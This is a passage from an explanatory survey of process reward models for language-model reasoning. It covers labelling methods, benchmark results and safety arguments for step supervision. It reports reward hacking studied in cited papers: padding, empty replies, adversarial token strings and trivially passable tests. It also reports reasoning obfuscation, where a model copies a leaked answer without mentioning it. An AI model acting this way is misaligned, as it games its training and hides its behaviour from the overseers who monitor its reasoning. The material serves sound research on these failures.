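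The PRM was nevertheless very good at choosing among finished solutions. Given 1,860 attempts per problem, it selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it selected a correct answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. In one published example, the solution divided 91 by 3 and got 31, and the PRM detected the error. It missed a subtler error in a probability problem, where the solution counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour instead of ten.

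Software can sometimes replace human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A step counts as incorrect if Lean rejects its translation. One sound step used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it was labelled incorrect because its translation referred to a library theorem in the wrong form. Definitions of a correct step also differ. The Lean labels count a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity.

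### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts and defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer writes N continuations from the end of each step, with final answers a₁ to a_N. If a* is the right answer, the step can get a hard or a soft label:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if any } a_j=a^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

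Wang, Li and colleagues compared the hard labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from school word problems. With four continuations, 86% of the labels matched. With more continuations, fewer matched, which they attributed to wrong steps getting good labels.

A short calculation shows why. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the mistake gets a good hard label with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 for four continuations, 0.57 for eight and more than 0.99 for 64. The false factorization of 36, with its 0.70 chance of success, would almost always get a good label with eight continuations. On hard problems the opposite error occurs, and a correct step that leads to success only 5% of the time gets a bad label about two thirds of the time with eight continuations.

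More sampling makes the soft label more precise, but for the false factorization it converges on 0.70, which is the chance of reaching the correct final answer from that step, not the chance that the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues say a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model predicts future success. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* similarly argues that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. It uses a language model to look for later self-corrections and lower the labels of the steps they corrected.

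Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different kinds of labels and tested them. The F1 score below combines accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at recognizing error-free ones. The last column is the share of problems solved when the PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
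| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. That makes sense if training on rollout labels makes a PRM predict success, because choosing a solution with the right final answer mainly requires predicting success well. But the gaps in the last column are small, and majority vote beat all three PRMs with 66.2%.

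The differences in finding errors are much larger. On the hardest olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels located the error in 12% of flawed solutions and recognized 54% of the sound ones, compared with 30% and 86% for the PRM trained on human labels. The judge's labels and the rollout labels cover the same solutions, so comparing those two is fair. The human labels cover different solutions, which may explain some of the lead of the PRM trained on them.

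### Labels from final answers alone

A method that needs less compute gives every step in a response the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The best prediction of this label is again the chance of success, so the method amounts to using one rollout per step, while the network averages over many similar responses.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a scorer this way. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the outcome is often undecided early in a solution. The researchers also warn that the result may be specific to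 mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores from outcomes in a less obvious way. It trains a language model π_φ so that the following quantity predicts whether response y is correct, where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and adding up a step's terms gives the step a score. The running total up to token t has a definite meaning:

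$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

This follows because e^{r(y)/β} is the ratio of the two probabilities, and averaging that ratio over the reference model's continuations gives the ratio for the part already written. The right-hand side is a kind of value that gives extra weight to the best continuations. A step's score is the change in this value, so it estimates how useful the step is. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to training did not improve results further, as one would expect if rollouts and outcomes carry much the same information.

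PRIME uses these scores in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps updating π_φ on the policy's latest responses and adds the step scores to the outcome reward. The step scores sum to r(y), so they conflict with the outcome reward only where r(y) is wrong about the answer.

Another recent approach judges a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. The scorer learns to predict the outcome mainly from its lowest step scores, so a failed response can have one bad step and many good ones. The scores then better reflect whether each step is correct. But the method still assumes that every step was good if the final answer is right. That is false when the model made a mistake and later repaired it, and it reveals nothing about the reasoning when the model copied the answer.

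### A language model as judge

Developers can also skip the training and ask an existing model to find the mistakes. In *CAPO* (2025), Xie, Shi and colleagues gave each response to a large general-purpose model, which listed the wrong steps. They collected four such lists per response and combined them by vote. Each token then received

$$R_t=2\,r-\mathbb{1}[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

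where r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A sound step earns 2 in a successful response and 0 in a failed one, and a wrong step earns 1 or −1. The false factorization of 36 would lose a point even if the response ended in 91, which neither GRPO nor Monte Carlo credit would ensure.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 31.2% with GRPO. Gains for three smaller models were about two points. The judge had at least 70 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed down from a stronger model. A developer training its best model wouldn't have a stronger one to use as the judge. Accuracy also depended on the balance between the two rewards. When the penalty for wrong steps was too heavy, responses filled up with long, simple, correct steps and accuracy fell.

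### The safety case for process supervision

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". They also found no cost in performance, at least in mathematics, which would make developers more willing to adopt it. The argument has three premises:

1. People can judge whether a step is good.
2. Training on their judgments produces steps that people would endorse.
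3. The endorsed steps are how the model really reasons.

Judging steps is difficult. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. Outside mathematics, the question labellers must answer can also be vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that look things up before answering, and checks its labels against those of a frontier model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Experts can also fail to recognise a strong system's good moves, as when top Go players first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder.

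The premise about training is weaker, because the policy learns from the scorer rather than from the people. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a policy in training moves steadily away from the text its reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs reintroduce opportunities for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed. Lightman and colleagues' results can't settle this, since they used their PRM only to choose among solutions, not to train a policy.

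The claim that endorsed steps are the model's real reasoning has the least support. A labeller sees only the text, and the derivation of 91 reads the same whether the model used it or copied the answer from the note. Uesato and colleagues say that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network, and that this matters most where a model might deceive.

How much it matters if the written steps didn't help produce the answer depends on what the steps are for. A proof with only correct steps is a good proof, however the model found it, and a student can learn from a sound explanation that played no part in producing the answer. But someone who reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing needs the steps to have helped produce the answer.

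### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school word problems. They checked final answers and also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. Two people rated 200 such solutions for each model. The low end of each range in the table includes only wrong steps that both raters saw, and the high end includes those that either rater saw.

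| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Flawed reasoning among correct answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Final-answer rewards | Scorer with outcome labels | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
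| Imitation, then rewards from that scorer | Scorer with outcome labels | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | PRM with human labels | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Training with final-answer rewards and training by imitation gave similar accuracy, but the model trained with final-answer rewards used flawed reasoning in nearly a fifth of the solutions that reached the correct answer. In a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing, it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total.

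In the third row, where the model had first learned from human solutions, adding final-answer rewards left the rate of flawed reasoning almost unchanged. This suggests that outcome rewards left existing flaws uncorrected more than they introduced new ones. The result fits Yu and colleagues' later finding that such training can sustain good reasoning but doesn't reliably teach it.

Human step labels were also less essential than the headline result suggests. The scorer trained only on outcomes did as well as the PRM, though the ranges are too wide to reveal a modest difference. Uesato and colleagues expect the two to diverge more outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result. The study counted a step as flawed only if it was incorrect, and the raters could not tell whether the model had used the steps they approved.

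### The same question on a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to school word problems with a model of only half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of a response's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses that were much too long. It used no learned scorer. The validity figures below come from 45 questions, and the accuracy figures come from the full test set.

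| Reward | Accuracy | Responses with valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |

The process reward raised accuracy by ten points, and the abstract says it also improved the reasoning. But in the paper's own results, the process-only model had the least valid reasoning of all, below even the untrained model's 56%. It wrote long chains with repeated steps and contradictions. Only the mixture with a little outcome reward did well on both accuracy and validity. A mixture with 10% process reward was less accurate than outcome reward alone, at 49.30%.

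Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be chance. The study also provides little evidence about finer credit, because the process reward averages the step scores into one number for the response, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage based on that number. A weak model may simply benefit from partial marks on problems it rarely gets entirely right.

### Approval without credit from later outcomes

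Another safety argument for process supervision is that an agent rewarded for results may learn early actions that corrupt the way people measure those results later. This argument holds even if the written steps aren't the model's real reasoning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which forecasts how useful the action will be, so later results give the action no credit. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With *MONA* it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests. The approval must not depend on observed consequences, which rules out rollout labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*. The method can't stop a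 single action that misleads the overseer, and it may keep an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they considered the risks from them limited. A step in *MONA* is also larger than a sentence, since it ends only when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment.

### Why outcome rewards took over

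DeepSeek's 2025 recipe for R1 rewarded mathematics and code using simple checks on the answer, although in 2023 step rewards had seemed the natural next stage for training reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues had used their process reward model (PRM) to train a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a learned outcome scorer instead raised it to 31.3%.

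Part of the explanation is that a PRM needs step labels and has to run on every response during training, while checking a number or running a set of tests takes little compute. Xie and colleagues also attribute much of GRPO's success to a reward that leaves the policy little to exploit.

A fixed scorer can also become less useful as the policy it trains improves. Before reinforcement learning, Wang, Li and colleagues' PRM was better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's solutions (37.3% vs. 35.1%). Afterwards it was worse (41.1% vs. 42.3%). They concluded that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model. Developers could keep retraining the PRM, but that adds to the cost, and an answer check doesn't become too weak as the model improves.

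Long chains of thought probably worsened the problems with learned process rewards. Human labellers had stopped labelling at the first error, which suits a textbook solution. But a reasoning model makes false starts and recovers from them, so penalizing every wrong step may discourage the exploration that leads to the answer.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the literature that PRMs are often better than outcome scorers for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, and training with PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking.

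Researchers have since used PRMs mostly where answers are not easy to check or where nobody is training the policy on PRM scores. PRMs rank finished answers, guide searches and filter model-written training data. *PRO-Step* applies them to document search and *LeanPRM* to proofs in ordinary language. Other PRMs score agents' actions, and their labels tend to come from eventual outcomes because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. Ranking finished answers does not influence how the policy writes, but filtering training data influences the next model, which learns to imitate the text the PRM accepted.

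## Steps written to please the scorer

A policy trained on the scores of a process reward model (PRM) learns to write steps that score well. This works as intended only while good reasoning is the easiest way to get a high score. A PRM scores only the text, so a step can also score well because it sounds right or makes no claim that could be wrong. Training can then fill a response with steps that don't help reach the answer.

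### Adding up scores rewards padding

Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to every step in the divisor example. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the four steps earn 3.80. Ten more steps like "Let me double-check" would add 9.50 without changing the answer. Adding up the scores causes this problem even if the PRM scores every step correctly. The table compares the sum with the lowest score in the response.

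| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| The four-step derivation | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| The derivation plus ten idle steps | 13.30 | 0.95 |
| One sentence promising to solve the problem | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The four-step derivation, answer copied from the note | 3.80 | 0.95 |

Neither rule separates the honest derivation from the one whose answer came from the note.

The survey by Liu and colleagues cites several cases of models learning to add correct but unnecessary steps, and describes two early remedies. One limits how far high step scores can accumulate. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so a run of unnecessary steps that all score 0.95 earns nothing extra.

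*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the usual way of assigning credit, in which each step gets its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one training example, a model asked to rotate a complex number wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps. The calculation contained errors, which the PRM scored below zero. Summing gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six calculation steps got negative credit, even those with high scores of their own. The update therefore taught the model to plan more and calculate less. In another example, a model answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps that had titles such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but it never calculated anything.

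### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If the steps score r₁ to r_n and step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t, before subtracting a baseline, is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w\end{cases}$$

The steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and the steps after it get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and then add them up as usual:

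$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores. It can't exceed the highest score, however many steps there are. If every step scores 0.95, the total is 0.95 whether there are four steps or fourteen. When the constant T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

The experiments used T = 0.1, which leaves a small reward for padding when the scores differ. If one of the four steps scores only 0.60, the total is 0.63, and adding ten idle steps at 0.95 raises it to 0.70. That increase of 0.07 is far less than the 9.50 they would add to a plain sum.

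Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. It found errors slightly better than the best PRM in the original ProcessBench results. They then trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
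| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verified answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only, minimum rule | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, minimum rule, plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

With the minimum rule, step scores alone did about as well as verified answers and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in around 30% as many updates. When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, well below its starting level. Mixing in verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

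The mixture with the minimum rule did best on all three models, but the 53.3% depends heavily on one small test. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three rewards averaged between 45% and 46%. (The 49.3% also seems to contain an error, since the five scores listed for it average 48.3%.)

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include what happened later. When step scores were the only reward, the minimum rule worked until about update 270. After that, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rates an opening pleasantry as harmless even when no solution follows. Cheng and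 colleagues consider this outcome inevitable when a PRM that scores this way is the only source of reward.

Another failure came from the choice of baseline, one version of which penalized responses for having more steps. Since the software split responses into steps at blank lines, the model stopped writing blank lines and put everything into one enormous step. One such response gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 instead of 30, and the PRM had only one step to score.

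Verified answers prevented the empty replies but not padding. In a run with verified answers and doubled step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive. The model then learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program didn't detect.

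### How well scorers detect bad reasoning

Padding exploits the way scores are combined, but a policy can also exploit errors in the scores themselves. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that introduces the constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. The PRM gave this step a score of 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer.

Song and colleagues argue that PRMs learn to associate certain phrases and formats with correctness because these were common in highly rated training examples. To correct for this, they look for internal features of the PRM that are more active on wrong steps with high scores, then average the score over versions with each feature present and absent. This improved accuracy when the PRM guided a search through possible solutions, but they did not train a policy on the corrected scores. The features come from mistakes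 that people had already labelled, and a policy in training might find others.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested scorers more systematically in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions, and measured how the scores changed. One scorer was the Qwen PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, which looks for errors, so a response's score is its lowest step score. The other was Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, so a response's score is the score of its last step.

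| Alteration | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier text | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Terser text | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| New numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

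A good scorer would give nearly the same score after any of the first four changes and a very different score after any of the next three. Both scorers handle the first four well, but their results on the next three are uneven. One altered example paired a question about the length of a red rope with a solution about a man's walk to work. On average, mismatches of this kind lowered a solution's score by only 0.32 with one scorer and 0.20 with the other.

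Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That conclusion fits Skywork better than Qwen, whose scores dropped by around 0.8 for two of the alterations. They also describe Skywork as reliably penalizing unrelated questions and Qwen as mostly missing them, but the average scores show the opposite.

They next searched for strings of tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score. With the smallest scorer, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter version, adding 100 tokens raised the average score on eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the average on eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings consisted largely of formatting and connectives like "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter version, and it slightly lowered Qwen's scores on new problems. So this weakness may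 mainly affect small scorers.

### Training on the scorer alone

Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it can exploit a PRM's flaws even when no one attacks the PRM deliberately. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. The responses were elaborate, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

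To find out what the model had learned, they had its responses to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Before training, the average score was 0.246. After training it was 0.641, and rewording the trained model's responses lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content. The attribution to style is persuasive. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, so a drop of 0.169 suggests that the policy had learned wording that the model scores especially highly. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is harder to interpret because accuracy was too low for it to reflect much better mathematics. A reworded response may keep its length, layout and appearance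 of thoroughness, and the scorer may reward those too.

The result also shows the limits of testing a scorer on fixed text. Wording made almost no difference in the table above, but ordinary rewording seldom produces the unusual phrases that a policy finds after many rounds of trial and error.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no error, the response's lowest score was perfect.

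The minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, gives no reward for padding, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. But it favours sentences that claim nothing over even a short derivation, because every real step is another chance of a low score. If each honest step has a 5% chance of a low score, a four-step derivation avoids low scores 81% of the time, and a forty-step one only 13% of the time.

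This experiment was an extreme case. The policy was small, the training set had 30 problems that it almost never solved, and no part of the reward depended on the answer, so accuracy had little chance to improve whatever the scorer did. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on thousands of problems within its reach, gained about nine points from step scores before it collapsed into the same kind of empty reply. A larger policy and more problems therefore seem to delay this failure rather than prevent it.

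### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

An empty reply contains no answer, so the simplest remedy is to make the step scores count only when the answer is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, a response earns

$$R=R_{\text{out}}+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

where R_out is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and R_proc is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning as a whole. A wrong program earns 0 however good its reasoning looks, and a right one earns between 1 and 2.

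Fan and colleagues compared this gate with simply adding the two rewards. Without the gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while the quality of the programs stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. With the strict gate, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with outcome rewards alone and 50.4% before training. On one benchmark it also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the model trained on outcomes alone, so padding does not explain its higher scores.

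Other papers have arrived at the same design. When *PAPO* (2026) trained a model only on scores from a grading rubric, the model's responses grew longer and its accuracy then collapsed. Multiplying the rubric score by correctness prevented the collapse. The paper's final method adds an advantage for correctness, computed over all the responses, to an advantage for reasoning quality, computed over only the correct ones. In *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematics, 34.2% of incorrect responses would have received high process scores without a gate.

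*H²R* also identifies a problem similar to the leaked answer. When a question states the conclusion to be proved, a model can write invalid steps and then copy the conclusion. A gate helps here only if the correctness check covers more than the conclusion, since the model already had that from the question.

A gate doesn't help when the model is almost never right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that gating stopped an agent from raising its reward while its answers got worse, but warns that on very hard tasks the gate excludes nearly every response and leaves nothing to learn from. The policy in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment would have had this problem, because at 3% accuracy a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 78% of the time. *What Broke & Why* recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

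The gate does not filter out correct answers that the reasoning did not produce. In the leaked-answer example, every response that uses the note passes. One that presents a neat derivation might earn 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. One that says "The answer key gives 91" would probably get a lower reasoning score, say 0.30, for a total of 1.30. Under outcome-only rewards, both responses would earn the same.

The gate also keeps training active when all the responses in a group are correct, because their reasoning scores still differ. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it is when the solutions are honest. But if a model uses the note every time, gated training would keep making its derivations look better, whereas outcome-only training stops changing the model.

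### Making every step cost something

Gates need an answer to check. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to prevent padding without one. Their scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was still on course before. The rewards for a response of n steps are

$$r_t=\log\big(1-h(t)\big),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

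The product on the right is the scorer's estimate that the whole response is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the reward and usually lowers it slightly. If every step has a 0.95 chance of staying on course, the four-step derivation gets a reward of −0.21, and adding ten idle steps lowers this to −0.72.

The scorer was better than most others at ranking finished solutions and guiding searches. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also used its rewards, without any verified answers, to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks. The average was 43.7% with verified answers alone, 42.2% with PURE's minimum rule and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM, which led the model to repeat itself at length while its accuracy fell. Some of these differences are probably noise. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model trained on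 the new scorer's rewards alone got 13 right, while one trained with verified answers as well got 10.

The paper presents these rewards as potential-based, but the potential isn't zero when a response ends, so the guarantee for such rewards doesn't hold. The rewards for a response add up to the logarithm of the scorer's final estimate, which differs from one response to another. Training therefore still rewards the policy for raising that estimate, and the policy could exploit errors in it. For example, the empty sentence, with a 0.95 chance of staying on course, would earn −0.05, more than the full derivation, unless the scorer marks a response without an answer as failed. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report no such collapse, but PURE's took about 270 updates to appear.

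They also report that the model became more reflective during training. Their measure, the number of expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" per thousand tokens, rose together with accuracy. But it would also count a "Let me double-check" that isn't followed by any checking.

### Using step scores to choose the training data

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores to choose which responses to train on, but bases the reward only on the outcome. Its method, PROF, has the model write more responses than it needs and scores their steps with a PRM. It keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores and the incorrect ones with the lowest. Responses with a single step or a very large number of steps lose points in the ranking, which discourages the model from writing its reasoning as one block or padding it with extra steps.

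In the divisor example, a response that factors 36 correctly and then writes 7 × 13 = 81 would have mostly good steps and a wrong answer. PROF would tend to drop it, so training would not penalize the factoring step as GRPO does. When the PRM is less reliable, Ye and colleagues recommend a variant that filters only the correct responses and picks the incorrect ones at random.

They compared PROF with outcome-only GRPO and with a blend that adds the average step score to the reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

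| Model | GRPO | Blend | PROF, correct responses only | PROF, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blend did worse than ignoring the PRM in all three cases, and its responses became long and repetitive. PROF's gains are modest, and it needs extra compute to generate and score the responses it discards. When Ye and colleagues gave GRPO the same compute, PROF still led by nearly two points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

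Unlike most work on combining the two kinds of score, the study also examined the reasoning behind correct answers. A language model judge found flaws in 26% of the correct responses that the 7-billion-parameter model gave before training. Discarding the half of these correct responses with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the PRM helped only a little. After training, the judge found flaws in 8% of correct test responses with GRPO and 6% with PROF. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the outcome reward, although the problems used before training differ from the test problems.

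Ye and colleagues also sampled eight continuations from each step of solutions that both trained models got right. PROF's steps led to the correct answer more often, by 9 to 37% depending on the benchmark. They take this as a sign of better reasoning. It may be, but the steps of the leaked-answer derivation would also score perfectly on this test.

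## When reward on the reasoning text hides what the model is doing

A step scorer that prefers a neat derivation to the sentence "The answer key gives 91" rewards the model for not mentioning the answer key. This omission is harder for a reader to notice than padding or empty replies, because the text shows no sign of the shortcut. Obfuscation occurs when training stops the chain of thought from revealing behaviour that still occurs. Ordinary credit assignment can cause this without anyone intending it.

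### How silence earns credit

Suppose a developer notices that a model is using the leaked answer to the divisor question, and lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions the note. The table gives the average reward for each way of answering.

| How the model gets its answer | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out honestly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
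| Uses the note and mentions it | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uses the note silently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The developer wants the model to go back to honest work. A penalty above 0.60 gives honest work a higher reward than open copying, but silent copying gets a higher reward than either, however large the penalty. The penalty would work as intended only if the model couldn't use the note without mentioning it.

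Now suppose the model already uses the note every time and mentions it in half of its responses. With outcome-only rewards, every response earns 1, so training no longer changes the model. With a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the note, the average reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives −0.25 to every step of the responses that mention it and +0.25 to every step of those that don't. Training makes mentions less frequent until no response contains one. Every response then earns 1 again, and a developer who looked only at how often the penalty applied would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the note.

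Monte Carlo credit is more precise, but that doesn't help here. The expected reward is 0.75 before the model writes "The answer key gives 91" and 0.50 afterwards, so that sentence gets a credit of −0.25 and the steps after it get zero. On average, both methods push the model in the same direction, so less noisy credit would probably just teach it to drop the sentence sooner.

Penalties on reasoning, or on outputs alone, can teach models not to mention their misbehaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes training environments in which reward penalties led models to hack their rewards undetected.

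### Aligned, independent and conflicting rewards

Some rewards on the text seem harmless. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in the right language, and a model can admit to copying an answer in good English. Earlier experiments had also disagreed about whether rewarding the reasoning makes it harder to monitor. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain why the results differ. They split the reward into two parts:

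$$R=R_{\text{out}}(y)+R_{\text{text}}(c)$$

Here y is the final output and c is the chain of thought. The text reward affects only which words the model writes. The outcome reward affects the computation, because the model must do whatever work produces a highly rewarded output. The researchers assume that the chain of thought starts out open, since current models tend to write down the critical steps when a problem is hard. They then ask whether it can stay open under both rewards.

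- The rewards are *aligned* if writing highly rewarded text makes the model do computations that also improve its output. For example, a reward for correct steps on the ordinary divisor question encourages the model to factor 36 properly, and the factors give it the numbers it needs for the sum.
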